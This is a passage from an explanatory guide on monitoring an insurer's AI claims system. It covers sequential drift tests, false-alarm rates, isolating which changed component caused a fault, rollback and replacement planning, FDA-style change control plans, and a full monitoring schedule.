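A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small falls instead of judging each hour separately. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of monitoring back to work by Page in 1954. After each result, the insurer calculates

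new total = the larger of 0 and [old total + (baseline − result) ÷ standard deviation − 0.5]

and raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit. Suppose the baseline is 90% and hourly results vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 points. Results of 88%, 86%, 89% and 85% take the total to 0.17, 1.00, 0.83 and 2.00. Subtracting 0.5 each time keeps ordinary variation from building up, and suits a fall of one standard deviation.

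The third remedy is an anytime-valid test, which the insurer can check as often as it likes without raising the false-alarm rate. It works like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Suppose the normal error rate is 10%. The insurer starts with £1 of imaginary money and multiplies it by 2 after each wrong letter and by 8/9 after each right one. If the error rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1, so the bets make no money on average. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the money ever reaches £20 to 1 in 20. If the error rate has doubled, the money typically reaches £20 after about 70 letters.

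In a long quiet period the money drains away, which would delay a later alarm. One solution is to split the £1 into 8,760 equal stakes and start a new bet every hour of the year. The next table uses that version. It assumes independent, roughly normal hourly results and a lasting fall of 3 points, from 90% to 87%:

| Method | False alarms if nothing changes | Average time to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|
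| Hourly test at 1%, uncorrected | About 88 a year | 11 hours |
| Bonferroni correction | 5% chance of any in a year | About 4 months |
| CUSUM chart with a limit of 10.2 | 5% chance of any in a year | About 21 hours |
| Anytime-valid test | At most a 5% chance of any | About a day |

The Bonferroni correction does badly here because it tests each hour separately, and one hour at 87% is unremarkable. It does better with sudden failures, and would usually detect a fall of 15 points within the first hour or two, whereas the CUSUM chart would need about three. The insurer could run both and divide the 5% between them.

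Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tried three methods on identical streams of scores from a language model that grades answers. A rolling test at the 5% level, repeated after every new score without correction, raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. The Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM chart, raised false alarms on 8% and 3%, but it detected a real change of model in 8% and 40% of runs. An anytime-valid test had a false-alarm rate of 3% and detected the change in 97% and 83% of runs. Li designed the anytime-valid test, and the Page–Hinkley test might do better with different settings, but the result for the uncorrected test agrees with the arithmetic.

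### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee of an anytime-valid test depends on assumptions about the data. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used one to monitor a forecasting system that corrects itself as new data arrive. On real data with no added errors, the monitor raised an alarm in all 135 runs, although the guarantee allows about 7. On independent artificial scores, the same program raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. The real scores weren't independent, partly because each forecast overlapped almost completely with the next.

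The alarms did damage because the system responded to them automatically. In one run, the response made the peak error 12 times as large as it was without the monitor. With two other forecasting models, the system broke down completely in all six runs. So automatic responses should do little harm when the alarm is false. The insurer could let an alarm immediately send more letters to staff, but have a person decide whether to roll back.

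Monitors often compare overlapping periods, such as the last seven days, recalculated daily. *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) reports that standard corrections then either become too conservative or fail to control false alarms, and sets the threshold by simulation instead. As with the drift tests, the insurer can replay the monitor on ordinary past months. If a rule that should give one false alarm a year gives three in six months, its threshold is too low.

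### Finding the responsible component

Suppose the insurer's forms get worse after both the language model and the lookup tool have changed. It still has access to the old versions, so it runs all four combinations on the same 1,000 recent letters:

| | Old tool | New tool |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 89% |
| New model | 88% | 80% |

The new model alone costs 2 points and the new tool alone costs 1, but together they cost 10. The other 7 points come from the combination:

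loss from the combination = (90 − 80) − (90 − 88) − (90 − 89) = 7 points

Even without using the pairing, the 95% confidence interval for this figure is about 3 to 11 points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. For example, the new model might write "Rd" for "Road" while the new tool no longer accepts abbreviations. A line of code that writes the word out could then recover most of the loss without a rollback.

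Restoring only the old model would have raised accuracy from 80% to 89%, and the insurer would have blamed the new model for 9 of the 10 lost points. Restoring only the old tool would have raised accuracy to 88%, and the insurer would have blamed the new tool for 8. The insurer needs all four results to see that neither new component is much worse by itself.

The insurer should first test the old versions of all the components together. If that combination also scores 80% on the recent letters, the new versions aren't the cause, and the letters or the labelling rules have probably changed. The number of combinations doubles with each component, so four components would need 16 tests. With that many components, the insurer can narrow the search by restoring the old versions of half of them at a time, then test every combination of the few that remain.

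Third-party components can be hard to restore. If the tool's operator has shut down the old version, the insurer can replay that version's stored replies, but only for letters where the model still sends the tool the same address.

If the insurer uses a second language model to grade the forms, a fall in the grades may also mean that the grader has changed. To check for this, Li has the grader regularly re-mark a fixed set of answers that people have already marked. Because the answers stay the same, only a change in the grader can change their marks. With 200 such answers and one re-marked after every five new items, the method never attributed an artificial change in the grader to the system in 60 runs. With 50 answers and one re-marked after every 20 items, it did so in 48 of 60 runs, because the falling grades set off the main alarm first.

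### Choosing a response

The response depends on how much harm the fault could do and how sure the insurer is of the cause. Most responses also depend on something the insurer has to prepare beforehand:

| Response | When it fits | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The alarm may be false, or the harm is small | Labelled letters, stored replies and someone with time to look |
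| Restrict use | The fault affects an identifiable group, such as storm claims | A switch that sends that group to staff |
| Roll back | A new version is worse and the old one still works | The old version, with its prompt, settings and matching code |
| Replace | The supplier can't or won't fix the component | A substitute that has passed the same tests |
| Withdraw | No safe version is available | Enough staff to do the work by hand |

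NIST recommends setting thresholds in advance for bypassing or switching off a component, and criteria for putting it back into use. It also suggests preserving evidence and reviewing the root cause each time this happens. The insurer should store its failed letters and the exact replies before it changes anything, because a rollback may make the fault impossible to reproduce.

The insurer can easily roll back the fraud classifier because it has its own copy. It can return to an older language model only while the supplier still runs that version, so this kind of rollback depends mainly on the contract. Suppose the insurer needs two weeks to test a new version, three to adapt its code and three to train staff. A contract that lets the supplier retire a version with 30 days' notice would leave the insurer about four weeks short. The insurer should ask for at least eight weeks' notice, with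 access to the old version throughout.

A tested substitute also goes out of date. The insurer should rerun its tests on the substitute whenever it accepts a new main version, and check that the two don't make the same mistakes. The address lookup may need a different kind of substitute, such as a downloaded list of addresses that is a few months old but always available.

Withdrawing the system is realistic only if people can take over its work. If staff need five minutes to fill in each form, 10,000 letters a month take about 830 hours, which is roughly the work of six full-time employees. An insurer without six people to spare could plan to handle urgent claims by hand and let the others wait.

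A rollback doesn't correct the forms the faulty version has already filled in. In ten days, that version handles about 3,300 letters. If it breaks 4% of them, it gets about 130 wrong that the old version would have got right. The insurer can find the affected forms only if it recorded which version produced each one.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

Reviewing every small update from scratch would be slow. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem with a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes a manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes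 without applying again each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application.

The insurer isn't subject to these rules, but it could use the same three parts for routine updates to its language model:

| Part | The insurer's plan |
|---|---|
| Planned change | A new minor version of the same model, with the same prompt, output format and role |
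| Method | Run both versions on 1,000 labelled letters. Accept the new one if it is at least as accurate overall, breaks no more than 5% of the letters the old one got right, and loses no more than 5 points on any claim type. Then use it for 10% of real letters for two weeks |
| Possible effects | Wrong dates or amounts on forms. Staff check all large amounts, and the old version stays available for 60 days |

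The upgrade in the first example would meet the first two conditions but fail the third because of the storm letters. The plan would not cover a change of role, so the insurer would need a new validation if it wanted the model to decide claims instead of just filling in forms.

The FDA's procedure is well established for conventional AI. Akin Gump's *FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024) traces the idea to a 2019 white paper and dates the first final version of the guidance to December 2024. The current version is from August 2025. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) reports that an international forum of device regulators has since published its own guidance on such plans for software.

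The procedure fits less well when the manufacturer doesn't control the change. Many generative AI devices use another company's model, which that company may update after the device is on sale. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), it sets no requirements, invites comments until 19 October 2026, and raises the possibility that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. The insurer has the same problem with its hosted model. Its plan should treat an unannounced change as an unapproved one and restrict the model's use until the changed model passes the paired test.

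### The insurer's monitoring plan

The head of claims analytics is responsible for the plan below, which brings the checks together. A named deputy can restrict or stop the system when she is away. "Paired test" means the comparison and pass marks in the update plan.

| Component | Measure | Frequency | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Versions, file hashes and tool list compared with the inventory | At each start or connection | Any unexplained difference | Keep or restore the accepted version; if impossible, restrict use and test |
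| Language model | Test prompts for hidden changes | Hourly | Set by replaying past months, for at most one false alarm a year | Run the paired test against stored replies |
| Language model | Correct forms in a random sample of 200 | Monthly | 169 or fewer | Send doubtful letters to staff; restore components one at a time |
| Fraud classifier | Mix of claim types and share of claims flagged | Weekly | Outside the range of ordinary past weeks | Label extra claims of the type that changed |
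| Fraud classifier | Catch rate, from flagged and unflagged claims | Monthly, for claims nine months old | Below 75% | Add manual checks; retrain or replace |
| Fraud classifier | Honest claims flagged, by customer group | Quarterly | Gap between groups clearly wider than in the accepted version | Send affected claims to staff; correct and retest |
| Lookup tool | 50 known addresses, rotated from a set of 500 | Daily | One unexplained error; two or more | Check by hand; switch to the stored address list |
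| Lookup tool | Real replies checked against another source | Monthly, 200 replies | Three or more wrong | Add a second source; ask the operator for a correction |
| Bought dataset | File hashes and a sample of 400 labels | At each delivery | Any changed file, or more than 5% wrong labels | Don't train on it until the seller explains or corrects it |
| Whole system | Injected tool faults that lead to a wrong address | Quarterly and after each upgrade | More than in the accepted version | Block the upgrade or add a check |
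| Backups | Practice rollback and test of each substitute | Twice a year | Slower than planned, or a failed test | Repair the backup before accepting any upgrade |

The insurer sets the thresholds itself, and it should know what each one can detect. If the language model still gets 90% of letters right, a monthly sample of 200 will contain 169 or fewer correct forms, and so trigger the alarm, about 1% of the time, or once in eight years. If accuracy falls to 80%, the sample will trigger the alarm about 95% of the time. If accuracy falls only to 85%, the alarm has a little under a half chance of being triggered in any one month, so the insurer should also add the monthly results to a CUSUM chart.
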